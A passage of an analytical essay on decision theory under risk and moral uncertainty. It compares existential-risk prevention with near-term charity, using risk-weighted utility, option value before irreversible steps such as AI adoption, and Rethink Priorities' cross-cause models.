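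Buchak's own, stricter principle is that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew objects that this principle would apply even if there were only one chance in a million that the person was so cautious. He prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone the choice might affect, with extra weight for cautious people, and only when someone might come to harm. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, he expects the combined attitude to be risk-averse too, perhaps enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

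As an illustration, he suggests taking a weighted average of people's risk functions, but this undermines his conclusion. Suppose risk-neutral people receive just 1 per cent of the weight and everyone else has r(x) = x^1.5. The average is 0.01x + 0.99x^1.5. An even chance of 100 birds is then worth 35.5 instead of 35.4, but the long happy future gets about four times as much weight as before, which is enough to favour the Happy Future Fund. The argument for extinction therefore depends on how people treat chances of one in 100,000, and their ordinary choices between gambles provide little evidence about that. Similarly, the threshold for making a difference falls from a million to about 91,000 if 1 per cent of the weight goes to r(x) = x and the rest to x².

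Mogensen rejects the claim that respect for other people's attitudes to risk requires caution on behalf of future generations. One of his objections is that when a choice affects how many people will exist, we know of no acceptable way to combine different people's interests while respecting those attitudes.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, question whether these attitudes reveal what is good for people at all. They imagine two policies for Ann and Bob:

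| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Buchak's theory allows both Ann and Bob to prefer the first policy. Ann likes certainty, and Bob prefers a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. But in every column the two policies give the same benefits to different people, so an impartial planner should be indifferent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's preferences about risk probably don't reflect their best interests. They suggest that the climbers' leader should turn back because the others haven't consented to a serious risk of harm. Consent also explains why a doctor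 may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk.

Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect their attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple's child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the couple live. A child in a quiet suburb would grow up cautious, and a different child in the city would grow up to enjoy risk. If the parents judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they should choose the city, because the gamble looks better to the city child. This holds even if both the happy life and the unhappy life would be slightly worse in the city.

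Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that a very risk-averse planner should hasten extinction. She could instead work directly against permanent totalitarianism and other causes of a miserable future. In Pettigrew's model with k = 1.5, moving one hundred-thousandth of the probability of misery to the mediocre future adds about 15 million units, while the Quiet End Foundation adds 8.9 million. A quiet end is also unrealistic, because voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and violent means would raise the chance of a long miserable future for any survivors.

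They do find one way in which Buchak's theory weakens the case for keeping humanity going. In their example, all civilisations have a 30 per cent chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 each. Either all become dystopias or all become utopias. A planet without civilisation is worth 0. With r(x) = x², the gamble scores −2, so the planner would rather have no civilisation at all. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to stop civilisation from arising on a second planet as well. Ending humanity now leaves the gamble on that planet and scores −2. Waiting scores −15.5, even though it might let the planner prevent a gamble she doesn't want. The possibility of emptying both planets adds a middle outcome, which reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst.

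## How does the chance to learn before an irreversible step alter the choice?

So far the planner has made a single choice using only what she knows now. Often she could wait and learn more, but this helps only if she can still act on what she learns. An irreversible step ends her chance to respond to later evidence, and this loss doesn't appear in the decision table. A large negative utility measures how bad an outcome is, but not how long she could still avoid it.

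### Adopting now or waiting

Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, adopting it in either period causes a permanent loss of D. Because one period's benefit is 1, D is the loss ratio for this choice.

If the planner must decide now or never, refusing is worth 0 and adopting is worth

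0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × D = 1.8 − 0.1D,

so she adopts when D is below 18. But suppose she can wait one period, by the end of which she will know whether the technology is safe. She would then adopt it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Adopting at once is better only when 1.8 − 0.1D is greater than 0.9, which means D must be below 9.

| D | Refuse | Adopt now | Wait one period | Best choice |
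|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Adopt now |
| 12 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Wait |
| 20 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Wait |

When D is 12, a one-period table has the right harm but still leads to the wrong choice, because it compares adopting now (0.6) only with refusing (0) and leaves out waiting. Exaggerating the harm wouldn't fix this, because if the planner entered 20 instead of 12, she would refuse the technology for ever, which is also worse than waiting.

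Two 1974 papers established the general result. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when its future value was uncertain. They showed that preserving it has extra value if people may learn more later, even for a planner who is neutral about risk. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, or simply *option value*. In the example with D at 12, a planner who waited without learning would refuse the technology in the second period too, so waiting would be worth 0. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting to 0.9, so the quasi-option value is 0.9.

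Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. In the example, they would make this mistake whenever D is between 9 and 18.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied similar reasoning to business investment. A firm should invest only when delay would cost it more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Here, waiting gives up 0.9 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 0.1D.

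Waiting one period gives up the same benefit however long the technology lasts. With benefits over 100 periods instead of two, the now-or-never limit rises from 18 to 900, but adopting at once still beats a one-period wait only when D is below 9. Centuries of benefits may therefore be a good reason to adopt the technology eventually, but not to adopt it this year.

### When waiting teaches little

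The example assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that it exposes a harmful technology with probability c, never raises a false alarm, and leaves the planner to adopt if nothing turns up. Waiting is then worth

0.9 − 0.1(1 − c)D.

Testing first is better than adopting now when cD is greater than 9, and better than refusing altogether when (1 − c)D is less than 9. When D is 12, c must be above 0.75 for both to hold. Whatever the value of D, both can hold only if c is above 0.5, so in this example a test that catches fewer than half of harmful technologies is useless.

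For losses as large as extinction, even a very good test may not justify adopting a technology that passes it. If one period's benefit is 10,000 lives saved, D is 800,000 when the planner counts only people alive today. A test that catches 99.9 per cent of harmful technologies leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance that the technology is harmful and passes. The expected loss from adopting it after the test is then 80 times one period's benefit. The expected gain is only 0.9 if the benefits last one period, so they would have to last at least 89 periods for the technology to be worth adopting. A planner with a very high L may therefore agree to wait for evidence but never find it strong enough.

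The preference for keeping options open also has exceptions when people can adopt by degrees and benefits aren't proportional to scale. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this preference holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A society that badly needs the benefits now may reasonably take an irreversible step that a more patient one would postpone.

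### Gradual adoption

A planner may also be able to adopt a technology in some parts of the economy and not others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread disinformation or cyberattacks, that harms the sectors using the new technology. Some of those sectors then can't switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

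Their planner learns simply because time passes. If the disaster is coming, it has a constant chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year makes her more confident that it isn't. Before it arrives, she uses the new technology in a sector when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left-hand side is this year's gain from switching. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is her current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck, where δ is the damage, g_N and g_O are the growth rates and ρ is the discount rate.

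In their numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The two technologies are equally good at the start, and the old one improves by 2 per cent a year. The formula gives these dates:

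| Yearly growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. A faster-growing technology is worth trying sooner, but full adoption should come later. Misusing it would do more damage, and since most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small share of them. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

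Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a temporary ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors.

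They advise caution in interpreting these results, since nobody knows the true parameter values. The model assumes that the planner is neutral about risk and that her rate of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. It is also poorly suited to extinction risks. Holding back most sectors limits the damage when each sector's harm is separate, but if misuse in one sector could kill everyone, the planner would have to weigh humanity's entire future against the gain in the first sector to adopt.

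### When people learn only by using the technology

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. If people can learn about harm only by using a technology, the argument for waiting may fail.

Suppose the technology, if harmful, causes a loss of 12 in each period of use, and the planner can learn whether it is harmful only by using it for one period. She expects to lose 0.3 in the first period, since 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. If she can withdraw the technology, she continues only when it is safe, so she expects to gain 0.9 in the second period. Adopting now is then worth 0.6 in total, while waiting is worth 0. If she can't withdraw it, adopting is worth 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, and she should refuse.

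In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses a model of this kind to argue against delaying AI. He compares learning through use with "lab learning", which doesn't require anyone to adopt the technology. The table gives the effect of each on early adoption, compared with having no chance to learn. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt the technology even without learning more.

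| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, can be faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The chance to learn may lead a pessimist to adopt a technology faster, even when adoption is irreversible, because she can start small. Suppose the harm causes a loss of 10 per period and she can't withdraw the technology. Full adoption is worth −0.2, so without a chance to learn she would refuse. But suppose adopting at 45 per cent of full scale gives her a 45 per cent chance of discovering any harm. Starting at that scale and expanding only if she finds none is then worth about 0.1.

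Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines but may miss harms that depend on how people react. A test might show that generative AI makes schoolwork harder to assess, but not whether, over several years, students would lose motivation or use it to learn more. He also recommends funding different kinds of AI system, so that a safer one is available if the dominant design turns out to be harmful.

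His argument is strongest for the harms he mainly discusses, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, because people can observe these and respond. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Smaller accidents might still provide warnings, but a planner who relies on them has to assume that they will come first and that people will understand them in time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never scale it back, and it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises as evidence of safety accumulates. Under the cap, the company can expand the technology as slowly as it likes. If it holds back because of something it has learned, the regulator would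 want it to hold back too, since society has even more reason to be cautious. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. They leave open where the cap should be and how to enforce it.

Some critics now say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. But a safe outcome doesn't show that waiting would have been a mistake. When D is 12 in the two-period example, waiting is the better choice even though the technology turns out to be safe nine times in ten.

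A small trial may provide the information at less risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies buying AI systems. A paid pilot keeps a company's options open, as waiting does, but also teaches the company about using AI in its own work, which waiting does not. If only a pilot would reveal the truth in the two-period example, the planner should give up as much as 0.3 to run one when D is 12. This works only if the pilot is too small to cause the permanent loss.

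### What a pause in AI development could achieve

AI developers could also use a delay to make a system safer. In the model by Gan described earlier, a laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops AI along its original path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so a year's delay cuts the share it needs for that path from half to one eighth, leaving more for safety. If safety research is as productive as in the model's main scenario, customers lose the least when the laboratory spends seven and a half months on safety first. They then lose 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

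In Gan's analysis, a pause stops the risk of training a more powerful model but not the risk of operating existing models. A later pause may be more useful if researchers learn more from advanced systems, but it doesn't reduce the danger before it begins. Bostrom often finds it best for developers to move quickly to human-level AI, then delay briefly before deploying it fully.

Competition makes waiting less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models companies that could learn about safety by waiting but might lose the market to a rival. In the two-period example with D at 12, suppose a rival that adopts the technology during the wait takes all the benefits, while everyone shares any harm. A company that waited then expects to lose 1.2. If the rival moves first with probability r, waiting is worth 0.9 − 2.1r, which is better than adopting now only when r is below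 one in seven. A planner who cares about everyone's benefits would still prefer to wait, because if the rival moves first, society is no worse off than if she had adopted at once.

### Irreversible costs of waiting

People also die while society waits. If a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful and would otherwise save 10,000 lives in each period, a one-period delay fails to save 9,000 lives on average. Bostrom, who counts only people already alive, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because all these people will die without further medical progress.

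These deaths are as permanent as those in a catastrophe, but that alone does not give preventing them an option value. The planner has already counted them in the benefits she loses by waiting. They would add option value only if acting now kept open a choice that she might later want. Reducing some near-term harms early does have its own option value, because those harms close off choices. A school system that comes to depend on a bad technology may be unable to give it up, and a persecuted community that loses its language may be unable to recover it.

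Spending on prevention can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of spending on equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. A planner who builds a specialised facility against a threat that turns out not to exist can't recover the money to spend it on malaria programmes.

Suppose a threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and removing it costs 1, the value of the near-term programme. If the planner can find out next year whether it is real, waiting lowers the expected cost from 1 to 0.1, provided the catastrophe can't happen in the meantime. But if a real threat has a probability x of striking during that year, the expected cost of waiting is

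0.1 × [(1 − x) + xL].

Waiting is better when x(L − 1) is less than 9. When L is 12, this holds for x up to about 82 per cent, but when L is 800,000, x must be below about 1 in 89,000. Option value is therefore a good reason to delay spending on a distant threat, but a poor one if the catastrophe could happen before the evidence arrives.

### Two meanings of irreversible harm

Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes two narrower things people often mean when they call a harm irreversible.

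Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) uses the idea of option value to propose an *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*, under which regulators who don't know how large or how likely a permanent harm is should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this payment as a premium for keeping the status quo while people gather information. In the two-period example with D at 12, the planner should give up at most 0.3 to keep the option, which is the difference in value between waiting and adopting now. She should give up nothing for it if nothing she could learn would change her decision.

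The other idea is that some losses are different in kind, so nothing else makes up for them. Sunstein thinks option value fits climate change best, while this second idea fits the extinction of an endangered species. Even if biologists had nothing left to learn about the species, more money or more animals of another species couldn't replace it.

Human extinction is irreversible in both senses, because it would end every chance to learn and respond and would destroy things that have no substitute. Many near-term harms are also irreversible in the second sense. Parents who lose a child to malaria don't regard a later benefit, or another child, as a replacement. A planner who gives extra weight to irreplaceable losses must therefore give it to those deaths too, which may raise the value of the near-term programme as much as that of preventing extinction.

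## What have models that compare these causes directly found?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable donors, has compared programmes against existential risk with programmes against near-term harms under several decision rules. In a 2023 series of studies, it set out to test the claims that donors should maximise expected value and that doing so favours existential-risk work above everything else. Since 2026 it has also used a model of this kind to divide real donations. Both projects include work to help farmed animals, which on Rethink Priorities' assumptions is the strongest competitor to existential-risk work.

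### Nine programmes under several attitudes to risk

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, written for Rethink Priorities' 2023 series, estimates how much good $1,000 would do in each of nine programmes. The two that help people now are the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, and a campaign for road safety laws in developing countries, which has about a 24 per cent chance of success. Three others help animals. One persuades companies to stop keeping hens in cages, another stuns shrimp before slaughter, and the third, which is hypothetical, would reduce the ammonia in shrimp farms.

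The other four are versions of two imaginary existential-risk projects. The "conservative" project will probably have some effect and is unlikely to backfire. The "risky" project is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm, but has a higher expected value. Duffy gave each project two possible periods of impact, one of 100 to 1,000 years and one of 10,000 to 100,000 years. A project that prevents extinction now gains only 500 years if an unrelated disaster would end humanity 500 years later. Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent per century implies that humanity's expected future falls within the shorter period, while a risk of 1 per cent puts it close to the start of the longer period.

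Duffy measured everything in disability-adjusted life years. To convert an animal's suffering, she multiplied the probability that the animal is sentient by its *welfare range*, meaning how good or bad its life can be relative to a human's. For hens, the probability averages about 90 per cent and the welfare range 0.29.

Under expected value, the existential-risk projects with the longer period do between 5 and about 100 times as much good as the next-best programmes, cage-free campaigns for hens and the ammonia programme for shrimp. With the shorter period, they do roughly as much good as those two. Even the weakest existential-risk project does better than bednets, which avert about 19 disability-adjusted life years per $1,000, so a planner who counted only humans would not face a close choice. If the welfare range of hens were only 0.01 to 0.04, cage-free campaigns would probably still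 do more good than bednets, but less than ten times as much.

Duffy then replaced expected value with several kinds of risk aversion:

- *Avoiding the worst*: she applied Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility to eight states of the world. In each, hens either do or don't suffer immensely, shrimp do or don't, and humanity does or doesn't lose its future.
- *Making a difference*: she applied the same formula to the change a donation causes. A project earns credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
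- *Weighted linear utility*: this is another way to judge the change, with extra weight for harms in proportion to their size.
- *Expected difference*: a project earns credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, whether or not one was coming. Because nobody knows how much it lowers that probability, Duffy added ambiguity aversion.

The table gives some of her results as powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

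| Programme | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst, high ambiguity aversion | Making a difference | Expected difference, high ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, longer period | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project, longer period | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky project, shorter period | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative project, shorter period | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
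| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky project with the longer period has the highest score in two columns and the lowest in the other three. Cage-free campaigns do well in every column. In Duffy's full results, these campaigns do net harm only at the highest level of weighted linear risk aversion she tested.

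Attitudes to risk also affect how programmes within a single cause compare. The road safety campaign is about as good as bednets under expected value, but a low to moderate aversion to having no impact at least halves its relative value.

### Why a small chance of backfiring matters so much

Duffy described aversion to making no difference by the chance of success someone would need before giving up saving 10 people for certain to try to save 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value needs a 1 per cent chance, while the person in the table's "making a difference" column needs 5 per cent. Someone who needs 3 per cent should reject all four existential-risk projects. An even smaller aversion is enough to make the risky ones worse than doing nothing.

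A low chance of success can't explain this by itself, because it would only bring a project's score closer to zero. The scores turn negative because the projects might cause a catastrophe. Suppose act X prevents a catastrophe with probability p and causes one with probability d. It makes a difference of L, −L or 0, and Buchak's formula gives it a score of

L × [r(p) − (1 − r(1 − d))].

If r(x) = xᵏ, someone who needs a 3 per cent chance has a k of about 1.31. When p is 0.001, r(p) is about 0.000115, and the score is negative if d is more than about 0.000087. X can therefore be worse than doing nothing even if it is less than a tenth as likely to backfire as to succeed. Under expected value, d would have to be greater than p. Increasing L doesn't make a negative score positive, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

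The same possibility, that a risky project might raise the risk of extinction, explains why ambiguity aversion counts against such projects even when Duffy judges the state of the world. Suppose act N leaves the risk at 0.011 and act X leaves it between 0.008 and 0.012. A planner who considers only the lowest expected utility compares 1 − 0.011L with −0.012L, and chooses N however large the loss from extinction, L, is. She would favour prevention at a high enough L if she were sure that X could not raise the risk.

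Duffy acknowledges that her comparison covers only small, one-off donations, ignores diminishing returns and indirect effects, and relies on guesses for many inputs. She also notes that her model of the future is simple and leaves out the risk of vast suffering. In November 2023, Rethink Priorities corrected its figure for the burden of malaria, which affected only the calculations about avoiding the worst outcomes. It found that the correction did not appreciably change the results of a companion study that uses the same method.

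### How much risk a billion dollars must remove

That companion study, also from Rethink Priorities, examines whether existential-risk work can compete with other causes when only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years are counted. It assumes that population and quality of life stay near today's levels or rise slightly. It models 12 scenarios for a $100 million project, varying the chance that the project has an effect, the chance that the effect is harmful, and the amount of risk reduction.

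The study measures reductions in *basis points*, each of which is 0.01 percentage points. A project that removes more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is at least ten times as cost-effective as bednets. In most of the scenarios, each basis point removed per $1 billion is worth about 117 healthy years per $1,000, so one can also work out what a project must achieve to match each alternative:

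| Alternative | Healthy years per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 19 | 0.16 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare range for hens | 73 | 0.6 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' range | 1,132 | 10 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp farms, Rethink Priorities' range | 1,471 | 13 |

If the near-term programme is $1 billion of bednets, the first row implies a loss ratio of about 61,000 and a break-even p of about 1.6 in 100,000.

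It is uncertain whether a real programme could achieve that, because the available estimates are judgements and fall on both sides of the break-even point. The study's three most conservative scenarios reduce risk by 0.15 to 0.8 basis points per $1 billion, which makes them roughly as good as bednets or up to five times better. But Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions about AI safety imply only 0.1 basis points, and Shulman and Thornley's package averages about 0.025, or 0.125 with the larger reduction they consider more realistic. On any of these lower figures, a planner who counts only the next few generations should buy bednets.

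Two of the scenarios have almost equal expected values, at 844 and 806 healthy years per $1,000, but different chances of failing or doing harm. In the first, a project has a 90 per cent chance of having an effect, and any effect has a 90 per cent chance of being good. In the second, these chances are 20 and 55 per cent, but success removes about ten times as much risk. With a slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm, the second project becomes worse than doing nothing, while the first is still worth funding. Evidence that a project won't backfire may therefore matter more to a cautious donor than evidence that it could achieve more.

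### A model for dividing a budget

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight grant-making funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The model behind the fund follows the organization's earlier *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*. Donors can run the new model with their own assumptions on the Donor Compass website.

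At launch, the researchers estimated each fund's effects in natural units, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided. They put the results in a grid of six time periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, and eight *risk profiles*. One profile is ordinary expected value. Others reduce the weight of optimistic estimates or give extra weight to harm.

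They then scored each fund under several *worldviews*, each of which combines:

- *moral weights*, which convert the different benefits into a common unit, originally one year of human life
- a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each time period
- one of the risk profiles
- an *AI-risk discount*, which reduces the value of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk. Someone who expects a near-term AI catastrophe with a probability of 40 per cent would cut those values by 40 per cent.

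If act X in the decision table is AI safety work, cutting the near-term gain by 40 per cent, from 1 to 0.6, lowers the break-even loss ratio from 1,000 to 600.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much one of these inputs, the weight given to the distant future, can matter. It begins with a donor who has $10 million, values only humans, maximises expected value, and gives effects more than 500 years away a weight of 0.1. Under the model, she should give everything to Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological catastrophes. The model's estimate for funds of this kind is around 10³² years of human life in the distant future. She would have to lower the weight from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for GiveWell's global health fund to score equally well, so in practice an expected-value maximiser's choice between the two depends on whether she gives the distant future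 any weight at all.

The donor then changes only her risk profile, to one that discounts the best outcomes. It gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1 per cent of full weight to those at the 99th, and none to those above the 99.9th.

| Fund | Score under expected value | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
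| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

All $10 million now goes to GiveWell. The catastrophic-risk funds appear to do enormous harm, because the profile removes the few simulations in which they do the most good and keeps those in which they raise the risk of extinction. Beckstead and Thomas's tail discounting would instead remove outcomes from both ends. A donor who distrusts extreme estimates in general, not just optimistic ones, therefore has little reason to use this profile.

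### Combining views that disagree

A planner may be unsure which worldview to use. Suppose p is 0.001, and she has 40 per cent credence in a loss ratio of 1,000,000 and 60 per cent in a ratio of 500. Compared with doing nothing, N is worth 1 on both views, while X is worth 1,000 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

One method is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which means treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and averaging the values. X is better than N by 999 on the high estimate of L and worse by 0.5 on the low one, so its average advantage is

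0.4 × 999 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 399.3.

She therefore chooses X. She would do so even if her credence in the higher figure were only 0.06 per cent.

This calculation assumes that averting the near-term harm has the same value on both views, which then disagree only about how bad extinction is. But they might instead agree about extinction and disagree about the near-term harm. If extinction costs 1 unit on both views, N is worth one millionth of a unit on the first and 0.002 on the second, while X is worth 0.001 on both. The average advantage of X is then

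0.4 × 0.000999 − 0.6 × 0.001 = −0.0002,

and she chooses N. Her credences and both loss ratios are the same as before. Only the unit has changed.

William MacAskill distinguishes two problems in a passage of his doctoral thesis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015). One is whether values on different moral theories can ever be compared, and what would make such a comparison true. The other is what to do when they can't. If the planner is uncertain about a fact, such as how many people will live in the future, a human life can serve as the common unit. A common unit is much harder to justify if the planner is uncertain between a view about total welfare and one about individual rights.

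*Normalisation* replaces the missing unit with a statistical one. The book *Moral Uncertainty*, which draws on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord, has a chapter on such methods. In *range normalisation*, the planner rescales each view so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. X scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, while N scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The weighted averages are 0.4 for X and 0.6 for N, so she chooses N.

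But the result depends on which options she includes. If she adds doing nothing, which both views rank last, the scores become:

| | First view (L = 1,000,000) | Second view (L = 500) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act N | 0.001 | 1 | 0.6004 |
| Act X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner now chooses X. On the second view, X used to be the worst option and is now halfway between the worst and the best. As with minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed the ranking of the other two. In this example, she would also switch from N to X if she equalised the variance of the scores instead of their range.

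She could avoid comparing values and follow *the most credible view*. With 60 per cent credence in L = 500, she chooses N. This method ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how she divides up the views. If she splits the 60 per cent equally between loss ratios of 450 and 550, N is still better on both, but the most credible single view is now L = 1,000,000, so she chooses X. Voting avoids the second problem, because the two low estimates would together still have a majority.

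*Bargaining* treats the views as delegates who must agree on how to use the budget. In the version named after the mathematician John Nash, they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. A delegate with more credence has more influence on the product. Suppose that a share s of the budget goes to X and that returns are constant. If each delegate compares the result with her least favourite use of the money, they maximise

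(999s)^0.4 × (0.5(1 − s))^0.6.

The best value of s is 0.4, so 40 per cent of the money goes to prevention and 60 per cent to the near-term programme. The figures 999 and 0.5 don't affect the answer, so the delegates need no common unit. Here, this is the same as dividing the budget in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

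The methods differ more clearly when a good compromise exists. Suppose prevention has diminishing returns, so half the budget achieves 80 per cent of the risk reduction. The other half buys half the near-term gain. An even split is then worth 800.5 on the first view and 0.9 on the second.

| Method | Choice between N and X | Choice when she can also split the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, same near-term gain on both views | X | X |
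| Expected choiceworthiness, same loss from extinction on both views | N | Split |
| Range normalisation | N | Split |
| Most credible view | N | N |
| Nash bargaining | No agreement | Split |

Bargaining keeps a planner from giving her whole budget to a view she thinks is probably wrong, but it does this by ignoring the size of the stakes. Under constant returns, the delegates would still give prevention 40 per cent if the first loss ratio were 10²⁰ instead of a million. Someone who thinks the two views' stakes can be measured in the same unit will think this loses nearly all the expected value.

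The planner can apply the same methods when she is unsure about the decision rule. Suppose L is 800,000 and the two candidate rules are expected value and Buchak's formula applied to the difference she makes, with r(x) = x². X scores 800 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second, and N scores 1 under both. If she averages the scores, weighted by her confidence in each rule, she funds X unless she is more than 99.97 per cent confident in the risk-averse rule. If she follows the rule she finds more credible, she funds N once her confidence in the risk-averse rule passes 50 per cent.

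The worked examples for the Donor Compass include a similar case. A donor with $10 million has 20 per cent credence in expected value and 80 per cent in a profile that discounts the best outcomes. If she divides the budget in proportion to her credences and spends each share on the option that view ranks highest, GiveWell receives $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If she instead maximises expected choiceworthiness, which averages the two views' scores weighted by her credence in each, Sentinel Bio receives everything. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the astronomical scores under expected value. Sentinel Bio's score under the other profile is also astronomical, but negative, so if her credence in expected value fell below about 4.4 per cent, the average would favour GiveWell, which would receive the full $10 million.

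Rethink Priorities' earlier *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users represent their moral views in an imaginary parliament and try different methods for reaching agreement. Its developers found that factual assumptions and the choice of method can each change the outcome greatly. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* argues that these methods give profoundly different results even when the beliefs and facts are the same, and that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory.

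The planner needs yet another method to choose between these methods. Rethink Priorities assigns a credence to each one, runs the model with each, and averages the resulting budgets in proportion to the credences. This applies proportional division to the methods themselves, so a donor who prefers to maximise expected choiceworthiness would have no reason to accept it.

### The fund's allocation and the judgements behind it

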